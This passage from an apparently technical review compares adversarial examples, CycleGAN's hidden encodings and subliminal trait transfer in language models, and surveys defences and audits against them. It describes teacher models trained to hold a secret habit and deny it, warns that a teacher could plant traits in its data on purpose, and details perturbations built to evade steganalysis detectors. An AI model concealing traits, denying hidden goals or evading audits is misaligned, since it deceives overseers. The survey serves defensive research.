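Superposition is easiest to look for in the last layer, where each class or token has its own direction. Llama 3 8B, for example, scores more than 128,000 tokens from a 4,096-dimensional vector, so many token directions must overlap. The token entanglement account attributes subliminal learning to this overlap. A similar account of adversarial examples would attribute them to overlap between class directions.

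Stevinson and colleagues varied that overlap in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 by compressing each image's representation to between two and ten numbers just before the ten class outputs.

| Numbers before the class outputs | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack (2/255) | Average overlap of class directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.43 |
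| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.12 |

The overlap affected the form of the attacks. It predicted how a perturbation would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89 with two numbers and 0.16 with ten. But removing most of the overlap barely improved accuracy under attack. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these results that the vulnerability is not just a loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose along with ordinary accuracy. The results are also strong evidence that overlapping class directions are not the main weakness of these networks, so if superposition is responsible, it must be mostly in earlier layers.

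In language models, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) found that overlap between tokens' directions in the output layer can carry a trait from teacher to student. Madl fine-tuned teachers to favour a single token, such as a brand name, and trained students on the teachers' probabilities with that token left out of the loss. The students still gave the brand name an average probability of 0.40, up about 2,500-fold. The effect almost disappeared when Madl changed the token's output direction so that it no longer overlapped with those of its closest neighbours, but a random change of the same size left it intact.

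However, this kind of transfer does not require a shared base model. A student built on a separately trained model gave the favoured token an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.53 for a student built on the teacher's base model. Madl attributes this to similar overlaps in different models, because a token's closest neighbours are largely the same in each. The output layer therefore explains transfer between different base models, which mostly does not occur with number lists.

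Madl also tested number lists directly, with a favourite digit as the trait. The student's probability for that digit rose from about 0.00015 to 0.017, and removing the overlap eliminated the increase. The effect was small, however, and Madl does not claim that the overlap is the main way number lists transmit preferences.

More complex behaviour can pass from teacher to student almost without relying on overlaps in the output layer. In another of Madl's experiments, the teacher agreed with users' false claims. Students acquired 63% of this tendency when the loss excluded words of agreement and correction, and 59% when it also excluded the words whose directions overlapped most with theirs. In the experiment with a favoured token, excluding the overlapping words had cut that token's probability from 0.49 to 0.03.

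### Either effect can occur without superposition

Cloud and colleagues' digit experiment does not need a crowded output layer either. Its network has 13 outputs and 256 units in the last hidden layer, so all the output directions can be at right angles to each other. The hidden layers may contain superposition, but training the student also changes weights that every output uses. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses the experiment through these shared weights, examining how one training step on a noise image changes the network's prediction for a real digit.

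The earlier two-weight model shows that shared weights can produce a hidden encoding without superposition. Its preference for owls and its number output use overlapping weights, but the model does not represent more features than it has dimensions.

Adversarial vulnerability can also occur without superposition. The classifier that combined numbers A and B had two features in two dimensions, with no overlap, but its large weight on B still made it easy to fool. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Superposition could still be the main cause of both effects in large networks, but finding either effect is not evidence that superposition caused it.

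### The objection from network width

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones for the same amount of computation. *Robust Principles* (2023) also finds that robust networks have a lower ratio of width to depth than the standard ResNet-50. If narrow layers pack features more tightly, and tighter packing makes networks easier to fool, narrow networks should be less robust.

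Defenders of the superposition account can reply that it doesn't predict this, because two networks with the same features and the same total number of neurons have the same number of features per neuron, however the neurons are divided into layers. This reply works if different layers represent different features. But if every layer has to pass on the same information about the image, a narrow layer must pack it more densely, and the objection stands. In real networks, layers probably pass on some of the same information and also represent some different features.

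Other results on width are mixed. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* found no substantial overall correlation between robustness and either width or depth. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), narrowing the first two stages of a network generally reduced robustness, as the superposition account would suggest, but narrowing the last stage could increase it. These findings are evidence against a simple rule that narrower networks are more vulnerable. They are weaker evidence about superposition, which depends on the number of features as well as the space available for them, because a wider network may also learn more features.

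### What the overlap would carry

A common cause would also have to explain why the two signals reach different models. The example with 100 features suggests how it could. The attacker changes the target's own value by $0.45e$ and gets the rest of the $2.24e$ effect from overlaps. In a second network with the same features but unrelated overlaps, the contributions from the other features would mostly cancel out, leaving the target's own part, about a fifth of the original effect.

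A new network could learn the target class from that remainder, which fits the result of the permuted-label experiment. Gorton and Lewis similarly suggest that adversarial perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. A list of numbers, however, has no owl-related content that could leave such a remainder. The preference can affect the list only through accidental links, so a student with unrelated links would, on average, learn nothing about owls.

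Separately trained models can also develop the same overlaps between features. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy classifier, attacks transferred between such models 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the models to arrange their features in nearly the same way. Photographs contain many such correlations, but text probably contains few that connect animals with three-digit numbers. This account fits the main transfer results, but it was developed to explain known results and has not yet predicted a new one.

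Even if superposition makes models sensitive to both hidden encodings and non-robust features, it does not determine what these signals contain. An attacker chooses the target class of an adversarial perturbation. The cycle loss trains CycleGAN to put details of photographs into its maps. In number lists, the trait comes from how the owl or cat prompt changes the teacher's activations.

Blank and colleagues show the last point most clearly. Transfer stopped when they removed the teacher's steering vector. When they added the vector to a model with no trait prompt, the trait transferred through its numbers. The model's weights, and any overlaps in them, were the same in both cases. The overlaps may allow a trait to influence the numbers, but the trait transfers only if something has changed the teacher's internal state in the right direction.

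### An experiment on both effects

The toy studies measured either attacks or subliminal transfer, and they used different networks. A direct test of the common cause would measure both in the same networks. Researchers could start with a toy classifier like Stevinson and colleagues', add spare outputs for a student to learn from, and add a penalty on overlap to the loss. Raising the penalty would reduce superposition without changing the data or the size of the network. If superposition causes both effects, attacks should become less successful and the student should learn less from the spare outputs, provided ordinary accuracy stays the same.

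A matching decline would not rule out other explanations, since a penalty might make a network less sensitive in general. Comparing individual features would be a more specific test. If superposition is the common cause, the features that overlap most with a given target should be the ones an attacker changes most to activate it, and also the ones whose outputs teach a student most about it. General sensitivity would not produce this pattern across thousands of feature pairs.

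Researchers could also keep one feature at right angles to all the others, as Stevinson and colleagues did. Attacks through other features should then fail to activate it, and a student trained only on the other outputs should learn nothing about it. If attacks failed but the student still learned the feature, shared weights would be a better explanation of subliminal learning than superposition.

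## Whether the same defences work on both

Even if superposition caused both effects, a defence could stop one and miss the other. A defence can change the data that carries the signal, the model that reads it, or the loss that produced it. How well the defence works depends largely on whether the signal can adapt to it.

### Compressing and cleaning images

Saving an adversarial image as a JPEG file is one of the simplest defences. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A Study of the Effect of JPG Compression on Adversarial Images*, found that compression often restored much of a classifier's lost accuracy when the perturbations were small, but not when they were larger. The perturbations had been computed without allowing for compression.

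An attacker who knows about the compression can allow for it. The obstacle, as in HiDDeN's training, is that rounding gives no useful gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ran the image through the real compression but computed the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. A compressed image is so close to the original that this gradient is good enough. If the defence alters images at random, the attacker can average over many alterations $\tau$:

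$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[L(\theta,\tau(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier protected by image transformations to 0%. They averaged gradients over random transformations and used approximate gradients for steps that could not be differentiated. Of nine recent defences that they examined, they overcame six completely and one partly. SynthID-Image's training also averages over transformations.

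Purification adds enough noise to an image to drown out a faint perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of L-infinity size 8/255. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) used an attack better suited to the purification steps and reduced the accuracy to about 47%. An undefended network would score close to 0%, so purification still helps, but much less than it first seemed to.

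One way of using noise comes with a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classified many noisy copies of an image and took the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class gets a share $p$ of the copies, no perturbation with an L2 size below $R$ can change the answer:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

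Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and $p$ is 98%, $R$ is 0.51. On ImageNet, the method guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of test images against any perturbation smaller than 0.5. Recomputing the attack doesn't help the attacker, but the guarantee covers only small perturbations. The noise is also heavy, since 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels out of 256.

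Much weaker noise is enough to disrupt CycleGAN's hidden encoding. Chu and colleagues found that 3 brightness levels of noise or a single JPEG save ruined the reconstructed photograph. The linear unit in Goodfellow and colleagues' example suggests why. An adversarial change of 0.01 per input moves its sum by about $31m$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight, but random noise of the same size typically moves it by only about $0.55m$, because the noise's positive and negative values mostly cancel. The attacker needs to change only that one sum. CycleGAN's second generator has to recover thousands of separate details, and it has few numbers to average the noise over for each one.

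Ruining the reconstruction does not erase all the hidden information. Suppose two versions of a map are a distance $d$ apart and both receive noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best possible test identifies the version correctly with probability $\Phi(d/2\sigma)$. If the versions differ by one brightness level in each of 196,608 numbers, then $d$ is about 443 levels, and with noise of 3 levels the test is practically never wrong. A short message could therefore survive noise that destroys a hidden photograph, if the decoder had been trained to handle the noise. This is why HiDDeN's messages and modern watermarks survive.

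Purification works better than plain noise against such messages. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added noise to watermarked images and rebuilt them with generative models. This removed 93% to 99% of the watermarks made by RivaGAN, a particularly resilient method, while ordinary alterations removed at most 3%. They note that a watermark could survive by changing the picture's visible content, which the rebuilding preserves.

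### Shuffling and rewording training data

Number lists can't be blurred, but Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all of its answers. This kept the full set of numbers but removed their order and their link to each request. Transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano, and Simon Schrodi and colleagues found the same in Qwen and Gemma.

Hadley and Gultepe explain this by treating the teacher as a nearly random mapping from prompts to lists of numbers. Two similar sets of lists need not come from similar prompts, so even a small change to the lists can break their connection with owls.

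That explanation does not fit every model. Tang and colleagues rebuilt lists from number frequencies, which removed the same structure that shuffling removes, yet the rebuilt lists kept much of the effect in Pythia-160M. For the dog preference, they kept 62% of the effect at the end of the model's pretraining and roughly all of it at two earlier stages. The share depended mainly on the teacher's stage and hardly at all on the student's. Shuffling data from an unfamiliar teacher therefore may not remove the trait.

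One possible defence for ordinary text is to reword it. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) prompted a Qwen3 teacher to love an animal, then had it answer everyday requests and solve olympiad mathematics problems. They removed answers related to the animal and trained a Llama 3.3 student on the rest. They wanted the student to gain mathematical skill without the preference, so before training it, they had it paraphrase different parts of the data.

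| Part paraphrased | Answers naming the animal | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 77% |
| Requests only | 22% | 78% |
| Teacher's answers, a few paragraphs at a time | 11% | 73% |
| Teacher's answers, all at once | 5% | 53% |

Rewriting whole answers almost eliminated the preference, but it often made them much shorter and removed some of the reasoning that the student needed. Rewriting smaller pieces at a time avoided most of that loss. Since the teacher and student came from different model families, the signal was probably one that many models can use, such as a slight bias towards certain words. These results may not apply to signals that only related models can use.

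It also matters which model does the paraphrasing. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, used the biased model itself. GPT-4.1 nano, prompted to love an animal, reworded 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, and an AI judge discarded any version that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of an unprompted paraphraser, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The increase was under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and was not statistically significant for owls.

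Gisler and colleagues then had the model that preferred dolphins paraphrase insults about dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Blank and colleagues found that a preference for tigers also passed through paraphrases in Llama 3.1. Paraphrasing can therefore remove one model's trait while adding the paraphraser's own, so the paraphraser has to be a model that people already trust.

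Rewording only the requests has given mixed results. Schrodi and colleagues found it effective with number lists. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried it with worked solutions to school mathematics problems, but the student model still picked up the trait in many cases. This may be because a digit reveals the teacher's trait only in the context of the request that produced it, while some words in an answer reveal the trait whatever the request was.

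### Mixing and repeating the data

Schrodi and colleagues also reduced transfer by mixing data from teachers with different biases. A developer with one strong teacher can't do this, so Prasanna and colleagues replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the teacher's data with answers from the unprompted student model. The student then picked up less of the preference but also improved less in mathematics, and the trade-off was no better than with the teacher's data alone.

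Using fewer different examples worked much better. Training the student on 1,000 examples 16 times each, instead of 16,000 different examples once, cut the preference from 34% to 2% and left mathematics accuracy intact. The student could be memorising the repeated examples, which is how Feng and colleagues explain the weak effect of repeated number lists.

This defence may depend on training the student on the teacher's words alone. When Tang and colleagues trained students on a teacher's probabilities, a few hundred different texts, each used several times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. The probabilities reveal so much about the teacher at every word that a small sample is enough.

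### Making the reader resistant

Adversarial training is still the standard way to make an image classifier resistant to adversarial perturbations. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a large network that correctly labelled 93.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, and 73.7% under AutoAttack with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The attacks changed the answer from right to wrong on a fifth of the test images, even though the images are tiny and the network had been trained against perturbations of this kind.

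Nobody seems to have tested whether adversarially trained networks hide less information or recover less of it. There is reason to expect this in CycleGAN. If adversarial training made the second generator barely sensitive to small changes in a map, a faint signal could not determine its output. The first generator would have to make the signal stronger, and the discriminator might then detect it. But the cycle loss pushes the second generator to become more sensitive, so the result would depend on the relative weights of the cycle loss and the adversarial training.

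Adversarial training is also untested as a defence for student models. It reduces superposition in toy models, so if superposition causes subliminal learning, a base model trained this way should pass on fewer traits.

A simpler precaution is to choose a student whose base model differs from the teacher's. This stopped letter counting from passing to Nemotron in the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, and it usually weakens the transfer of traits through number lists. Prasanna and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B teachers that had learned a secret habit, such as favouring Russia's interests, and had learned to deny it. They trained students on the teachers' ordinary chat answers, then asked the students about hidden goals. Students with the same base model as the teachers described the habit in 65% of answers, compared with 18% for students based on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

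The same precaution failed in Prasanna and colleagues' mathematics experiment, where the animal preference passed from Qwen to Llama. They suspect that an animal preference passes between models more easily because it is much simpler than the secret habits.

A student that seems immune may also be immune only to one way of training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes models that did not pick up a preference from number lists under the usual LoRA training. Some acquired it after the researchers added extra tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors, so the lists did contain the signal.

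### Limiting what a student learns

Yanagisawa and colleagues let the student train on the biased data but penalise it for drifting away from its base model:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda(t)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{student}}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token predictions. The second term's weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero.

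In tests on five models, ordinary fine-tuning on number lists raised the probability of the teacher's animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and the penalty reduced this rise to 0.2. With worked mathematics solutions, the penalty reduced the rise from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the average gain in mathematics accuracy hardly changed (23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it). The penalty worked less well on some models. Llama 3 8B lost about 7 points of its gain in mathematics, and Gemma 3 4B still became 4.1 points more likely to name the animal.

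The penalty worked much better early in training than late. In another experiment, a student learned mathematics from solutions written in French and was then asked questions in English. The trait being tested, answering in French, was visible in the data, but it was easy to measure. Without the penalty, the student gave 74.6% of its answers in French, compared with 5.5% before training. Applying the penalty only in the first pass gave 7.3%, while applying it only in the last pass gave 39.1%. Stopping training early also failed to prevent the animal preferences, so students seem to acquire traits near the start.

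Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found that a penalty on large weights made subliminal learning much stronger. The results probably differ because the two penalties restrict different things. A penalty on weights still lets the student copy the teacher's number habits if it finds a simple way to do so, while a penalty on predictions discourages any copying of those habits. Yanagisawa and colleagues did not test why their method works.

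Another approach, inoculation prompting, trains the student under a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Developers remove the prompt after training. The student can learn to associate the behaviour with the prompt, much as the wolf preference became tied to the system prompt in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Prasanna and colleagues found that the method worked well when the prompt named a love of the right animal, and less well as the prompt became vaguer. It reduces accuracy only slightly, but someone has to know the trait in advance.

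Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, try to remove a trait without knowing what it is. They train copies of one base model on several different data sets from the same teacher and record how each copy's weights change. The skills needed vary from one data set to the next, but the trait should change the weights in nearly the same way every time. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ describes how the changes vary around it, their estimate of the trait's direction is

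$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\|S^{-1}\bar\Delta\|}$$

Suppose the trait moves the weights by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a skill moves them by 5 units, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.8 for the skill. The trait now dominates, although its original effect was a fifth of the skill's. Ilyas and colleagues' best classifier for Gaussian data, $\Sigma_*^{-1}\mu_*$, has the same form, so it also gives more weight to faint but consistent features.

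Egan and colleagues recovered the trait in experiments on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, then removed its direction from the weights with almost no effect on performance on the tasks. The prediction penalty and repeating fewer examples don't require knowledge of the trait, although Egan and colleagues state that all earlier defences do. Their own method doesn't require it either, but it needs several varied data sets from one teacher. It also returns a direction even when there is no trait, so somebody has to exaggerate the change and look at how the model behaves.

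### Changing CycleGAN's loss

Chu and colleagues proposed making CycleGAN less likely to hide information by adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, to hold whatever the visible map leaves out. They left this to future work and gave no results.

Bashkirova and colleagues tested two other changes. The first adds random noise $z$ to the map before the second generator receives it:

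$$\left\|G(F(x)+z)-x\right\|_1$$

A hidden signal about as faint as the noise then does little to help reconstruction. The second change adds a "guess" discriminator, which receives a real photograph and its reconstruction in random order and has to identify the reconstruction. An ordinary discriminator never receives a real and a generated version of the same scene, so its task is much harder.

The table repeats the earlier colour test, where a larger rise in reconstruction error means the model relied more on faint variation. It also gives each model's overall sensitivity to noise.

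| Model | Error rise, game frames | Error rise, aerial photographs | Noise sensitivity, game frames | Noise sensitivity, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 21.8 | 447 | 251 |
| With noise | 9.2 | 12.3 | 94 | 222 |
| With guess discriminator | 11.4 | 7.5 | 213 | 235 |

Both changes reduced hiding but did not eliminate it. The model with the guess discriminator still encoded road markings in its maps of the game frames. Translation also improved slightly, with the maps' average accuracy per object type rising from 22.6% to about 24%, though a model trained on matched pairs reached 40.4%.

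The training settings make some of these gains hard to interpret. In three of the four comparisons, Bashkirova and colleagues also reduced the weight of the cycle loss, which alone would weaken the incentive to hide information. They kept the weight the same only when they added noise to the aerial maps. In that comparison, the rise in error shrank by almost half, but sensitivity to noise fell by only about a tenth.

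Training with noise may also have led CycleGAN to a more robust encoding, as HiDDeN's noise layer did for its encoder. The discriminator limits how strong such a signal can become, but nothing in the loss prevents CycleGAN from learning one. Researchers could check by training a new decoder on the noise-trained model's maps and measuring how much of the photographs it recovers.

### Why a common cause does not give a common defence

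Whether a filter keeps working depends on whether the signal can adapt to it. Non-robust features in ordinary photographs don't adapt, so a filter that removes them will keep working, though it lowers accuracy somewhat. An attacker who exploits the same features can take the filter into account and search again. CycleGAN's generators can adapt only if the filter is in place during training, so compressing the finished maps still works.

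Subliminal traits are a by-product and don't adapt to a defence either, which is why simple measures such as repeating fewer examples can work. This could change if a teacher learned to control the signal, because, as Prasanna and colleagues point out, it could then plant traits in its data on purpose. Paraphrasing and mixing would then have to work against something closer to HiDDeN's encoder, and the results so far would be weak evidence of how well they hold up.

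In the table, "works" means that a defence removed most of the signal in the tests described above, and "untested" means that none of those studies tried the combination. A dash means that the defence does not apply.

| Defence | Adversarial perturbations | CycleGAN's hidden photographs | Messages trained to survive damage | Subliminal traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or JPEG compression of the finished image | Partly works | Works | Fails | – |
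| Purification with a generative model | Partly works | Untested | Partly works | – |
| Shuffling or paraphrasing the data | – | – | – | Partly works |
| Mixing in clean data | – | – | – | Partly works |
| Repeating fewer examples | – | – | – | Partly works |
| Random noise in training only | Fails | Partly works | Fails | Untested |
| Adversarial training | Partly works | Untested | Untested | Untested |
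| Using an unrelated model as the reader | Partly works | Untested | Untested | Partly works |
| Penalty for drifting from the base model | – | – | – | Partly works |
| Inoculation prompting | – | – | – | Partly works |
| Removing the trait's direction from the weights | – | – | – | Works |
| Guess discriminator | – | Partly works | – | – |
| Extra channel for leftover details | – | Untested | – | – |

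## Detecting hidden signals when auditing generated content

Several of these defences reduce accuracy or require extra training, so it helps to check content for hidden signals before applying them. Steganalysis has methods for finding faint changes in images. If hidden messages and adversarial perturbations leave similar traces, the same methods should detect both.

### Steganalysis of adversarial images

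Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, tested this with a simple filter like those used in early steganalysis. It predicts each pixel $x$ from its eight neighbours:

$$\hat x=\tfrac12\,(\text{sum of the 4 adjacent pixels})-\tfrac14\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal pixels})$$

If all eight neighbours have a brightness of 100, the prediction is 200 − 100 = 100, so a pixel that an attacker has changed to 103 differs from the prediction by 3. The detector averages these differences over the image, with less weight on areas where the neighbours vary a lot. It flags an image if the average is higher than for any of 50,000 unaltered MNIST digits. With this threshold, it never flagged an unaltered test image.

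The table gives the share of adversarial images detected, for attacks on an ordinary classifier and on an adversarially trained one. Brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Largest change to any pixel | Attacks on the ordinary classifier | Attacks on the adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
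| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

Attacks on the adversarially trained classifier are harder to detect because they change neighbouring pixels by similar amounts, which keeps each pixel predictable. But small perturbations rarely fool that classifier, and the filter detects most of the large ones. Together, the classifier and the filter either detected or correctly labelled at least 96% of the adversarial images at every perturbation size.

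The test was easy because handwritten digits have large areas of uniform black, where any change stands out, and because the attacks were not designed to evade the filter. The filter still missed every perturbation of size 0.05, which is larger than the limit of 8/255 (about 0.03) common in experiments with photographs.

Bonnet and Furon ran a harder test on ImageNet photographs with SRNet, a neural network designed for steganalysis. They trained it on 15,651 photographs and an adversarial version of each, made with a simple one-step attack. When set to flag 5% of unaltered photographs, SRNet detected 93.3% to 94.8% of the images from four kinds of attack. One of these attacks typically changed each colour value by about 0.2 brightness levels out of 256. It fooled both the classifier and the detector in 5.9% of attempts.

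A false alarm rate of 5% would be a problem in a large audit. In a collection of a million images that includes a thousand adversarial ones, the detector would find about 930 of them but also flag about 50,000 unaltered images. Fewer than 2% of the flagged images would be adversarial.

Bonnet and Furon then took the attacker's side. An attack usually produces fractional pixel values, which have to be rounded before anyone can save the image. They used this step to choose changes that are hard to detect. In one version, the whole-number changes $\ell_i$ solve

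$$\min_{\ell}\;\sum_i\frac{\ell_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\ell)<0$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ estimates how unpredictable pixel $i$ is, and $L$ is negative when the classifier gives the wrong class a higher probability than the right one. The penalty for changing a pixel by two levels is 4 where $\sigma_i^2$ is 1, but only 0.04 where it is 100, so the perturbation shifts from clear sky to foliage.

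This version reduced SRNet's detection rate only from 93.3% to 84.0%. A better version also divided the penalty for a change by nine if the change went in the same direction as earlier changes to neighbouring pixels and colour channels. SRNet's detection rate then fell to 20.7%, and the chance of fooling both networks rose to 69.9%. The perturbation was almost three times as large as before, but still too faint to see.

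Bonnet and Furon conclude that steganography helps the attacker more than the defender. This is probably because an attacker has more freedom than someone sending a message. The sender has to embed a set number of bits, while the attacker only has to keep one class's score above another's, which many different sets of changes can do. However, Bonnet and Furon did not retrain SRNet on the new images. Retraining might restore some of the lost detection, though the attacker could then adapt again.

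These results only partly support shared detection. The simple filter is a shared detector because it uses no information about adversarial images. SRNet shares only its design with message detectors, because Bonnet and Furon trained it on adversarial images. Neither study tested whether a network trained only on hidden messages can find adversarial perturbations. HiDDeN gives some reason for doubt, since it reports that a steganalysis program did no better than guessing on messages from an encoder the program had not trained on.

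### Reading the training data

A list of numbers has no smooth areas that a small change would disturb, so auditors of training data have started with simpler checks. Cloud and colleagues read many of their teacher models' outputs and found no sign of the traits. They also asked language models to classify the data by trait, and tried in-context learning, in which a model receives the examples in its prompt instead of training on them. Neither method reliably detected the traits.

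The failure of in-context learning is the most informative, because it rules out the explanation that each check covered too few examples. According to Hadley and Gultepe, even hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt did not help. Training on the same kind of data does pass on the trait, so the data contains the information, but a model doesn't extract it by reading the lists as text.

Ordinary text can pass the same checks. Aden-Ali and colleagues removed preference pairs directly related to the behaviour they wanted to produce, and the remaining pairs still produced it. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that neutral-looking text, including stories and code, can pass on the social biases of the teacher models that wrote it. Reading the text is better at detecting signals made up of meaningful words, such as the slightly religious vocabulary that an AI judge found in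 the phantom transfer data.

Nakkiran describes an attack on an image classifier in which even the labels are correct. It follows from the permuted-label experiment, where a network learned from pictures of one class that carried a faint pattern of the next class and were labeled as that next class. An attacker could add the same patterns but keep the correct labels. A picture of a cat would then carry a faint deer pattern and the label "cat", so a network that relies on the pattern would learn to link it with cats. The network would then label an ordinary photograph of a deer "cat".

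Nakkiran inferred this from the result of Ilyas and colleagues rather than running a new experiment, since the two cases differ only in the names of the classes. With perturbations of L2 size 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the network should give the shifted label to 43.7% of ordinary test images and the correct label to only about 16%.

Nobody inspecting these pictures would find anything wrong, but a test on clean photographs would reveal the problem because the damage affects the task being tested. A preference for owls, by contrast, need not affect any skill that developers normally test. In *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition*, most of the Gemma 2 9B students scored slightly above the original model on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Only the dog teacher's student fell sharply, by about 5%.

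### Comparing the data with a clean set

An auditor can also compare the statistics of suspect data with those of clean data. Suppose a certain digit makes up 10.0% of all digits in clean lists and 10.5% in a biased teacher's lists. The auditor wants to detect this difference in 80% of audits and accepts a false alarm in 5% of audits of clean data. The number of independent digits needed in each set is

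$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.105\times0.895+0.100\times0.900)}{(0.105-0.100)^2}\approx58{,}000$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the two rates. A list of ten three-digit numbers has 30 digits, so this takes about 1,900 lists from each set. Most experiments use at least 10,000, so the test is practical for a difference of this size. Detecting a digit frequency of 10.05% would take about 5.7 million digits.

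Real audits need more data than this formula gives. Each number in a list depends on the earlier ones, so 58,000 real digits provide less information than 58,000 independent ones. The auditor also doesn't know in advance which pattern to test, and testing each number from 0 to 999 separately would raise about 50 false alarms in clean data. Preventing these with a stricter threshold roughly triples the sample needed to detect a given difference.

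The clean set has to come from the same model without the trait, given the same requests and settings. Language models do not choose numbers evenly, even without an unusual preference. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) compared control lists with 30,000 lists from a Qwen teacher that preferred pandas. Both sets favoured the same numbers, mostly ones with consecutive digits. An auditor who used evenly distributed numbers as the baseline would have flagged both sets.

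A simple classifier trained to separate the panda lists from the control lists barely beat guessing. Given one list of each kind, it would score the panda list higher 53% of the time. The paper concludes that the two distributions are not meaningfully separable, but this holds only for single lists. If the scores in both sets follow bell curves with the same spread, 53% means their averages are about 0.11 standard deviations apart. Around 1,400 lists from each set would be enough to detect that difference with the same error rates as before, assuming the 53% is not itself a chance result.

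Simple counts may work better for some models than others. In Pythia-160M, Tang and colleagues found that a biased teacher's choice of first number became less varied during pretraining as subliminal learning grew stronger, so counting first numbers could be a useful check for that model. In GPT-4.1 nano, shuffling the number lists mostly stops them from passing on the trait but doesn't change how often each number occurs, so an auditor could not use those counts alone to tell the original lists from the shuffled ones.

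Even a clear difference doesn't identify the trait. An auditor who finds that a teacher model writes too many sevens can't tell from this whether the model prefers owls, gives harmful advice or only formats text slightly differently.

### Probes and gradients

More information may be available in a model's internal activations as it processes the data. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* ran number lists through Gemma 2 9B and trained probes to separate each animal teacher's lists from control lists. The probes were right 88.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

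A probe that had to classify each list as a control or as one of five animals was right only 34.5% of the time. It correctly identified 90% of the control lists but an average of only 23% of the animal lists. Guessing among the five animals would give 20%, so the probe had learned almost nothing about which animal was involved.

The 88.5% may also have little to do with preferences. The teachers had been fine-tuned to like an animal, while the control lists came from the original model. Any fine-tuning could change how a model writes numbers. Lists from a teacher fine-tuned on something neutral would make a better control.

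Hadley and Gultepe tested whether a model's internal state reveals the trait itself. They gave the original model 512 lists from a steered teacher and 512 control lists, then computed the difference between its average activations on the two sets. This difference did not align with the steering vector used on the teacher. That is compatible with the probe results, since two sets of lists can produce different activations for reasons unrelated to the animal.

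Gradients were more useful. Hadley and Gultepe calculated how the original model's internal state would have to change to make the teacher's lists more likely. In Gemma 2B, the average of these changes clearly correlated with the teacher's steering vector. A short calculation suggests why. Let $h$ be the original model's internal state and $h+v$ the steered teacher's. If $v$ is small, the average gradient over text $y$ from the teacher is

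$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{h+v}}\left[\nabla_h\log p_h(y)\right]\approx F\,v,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_h}\left[\nabla_h\log p_h(y)\,\nabla_h\log p_h(y)^\top\right]$$

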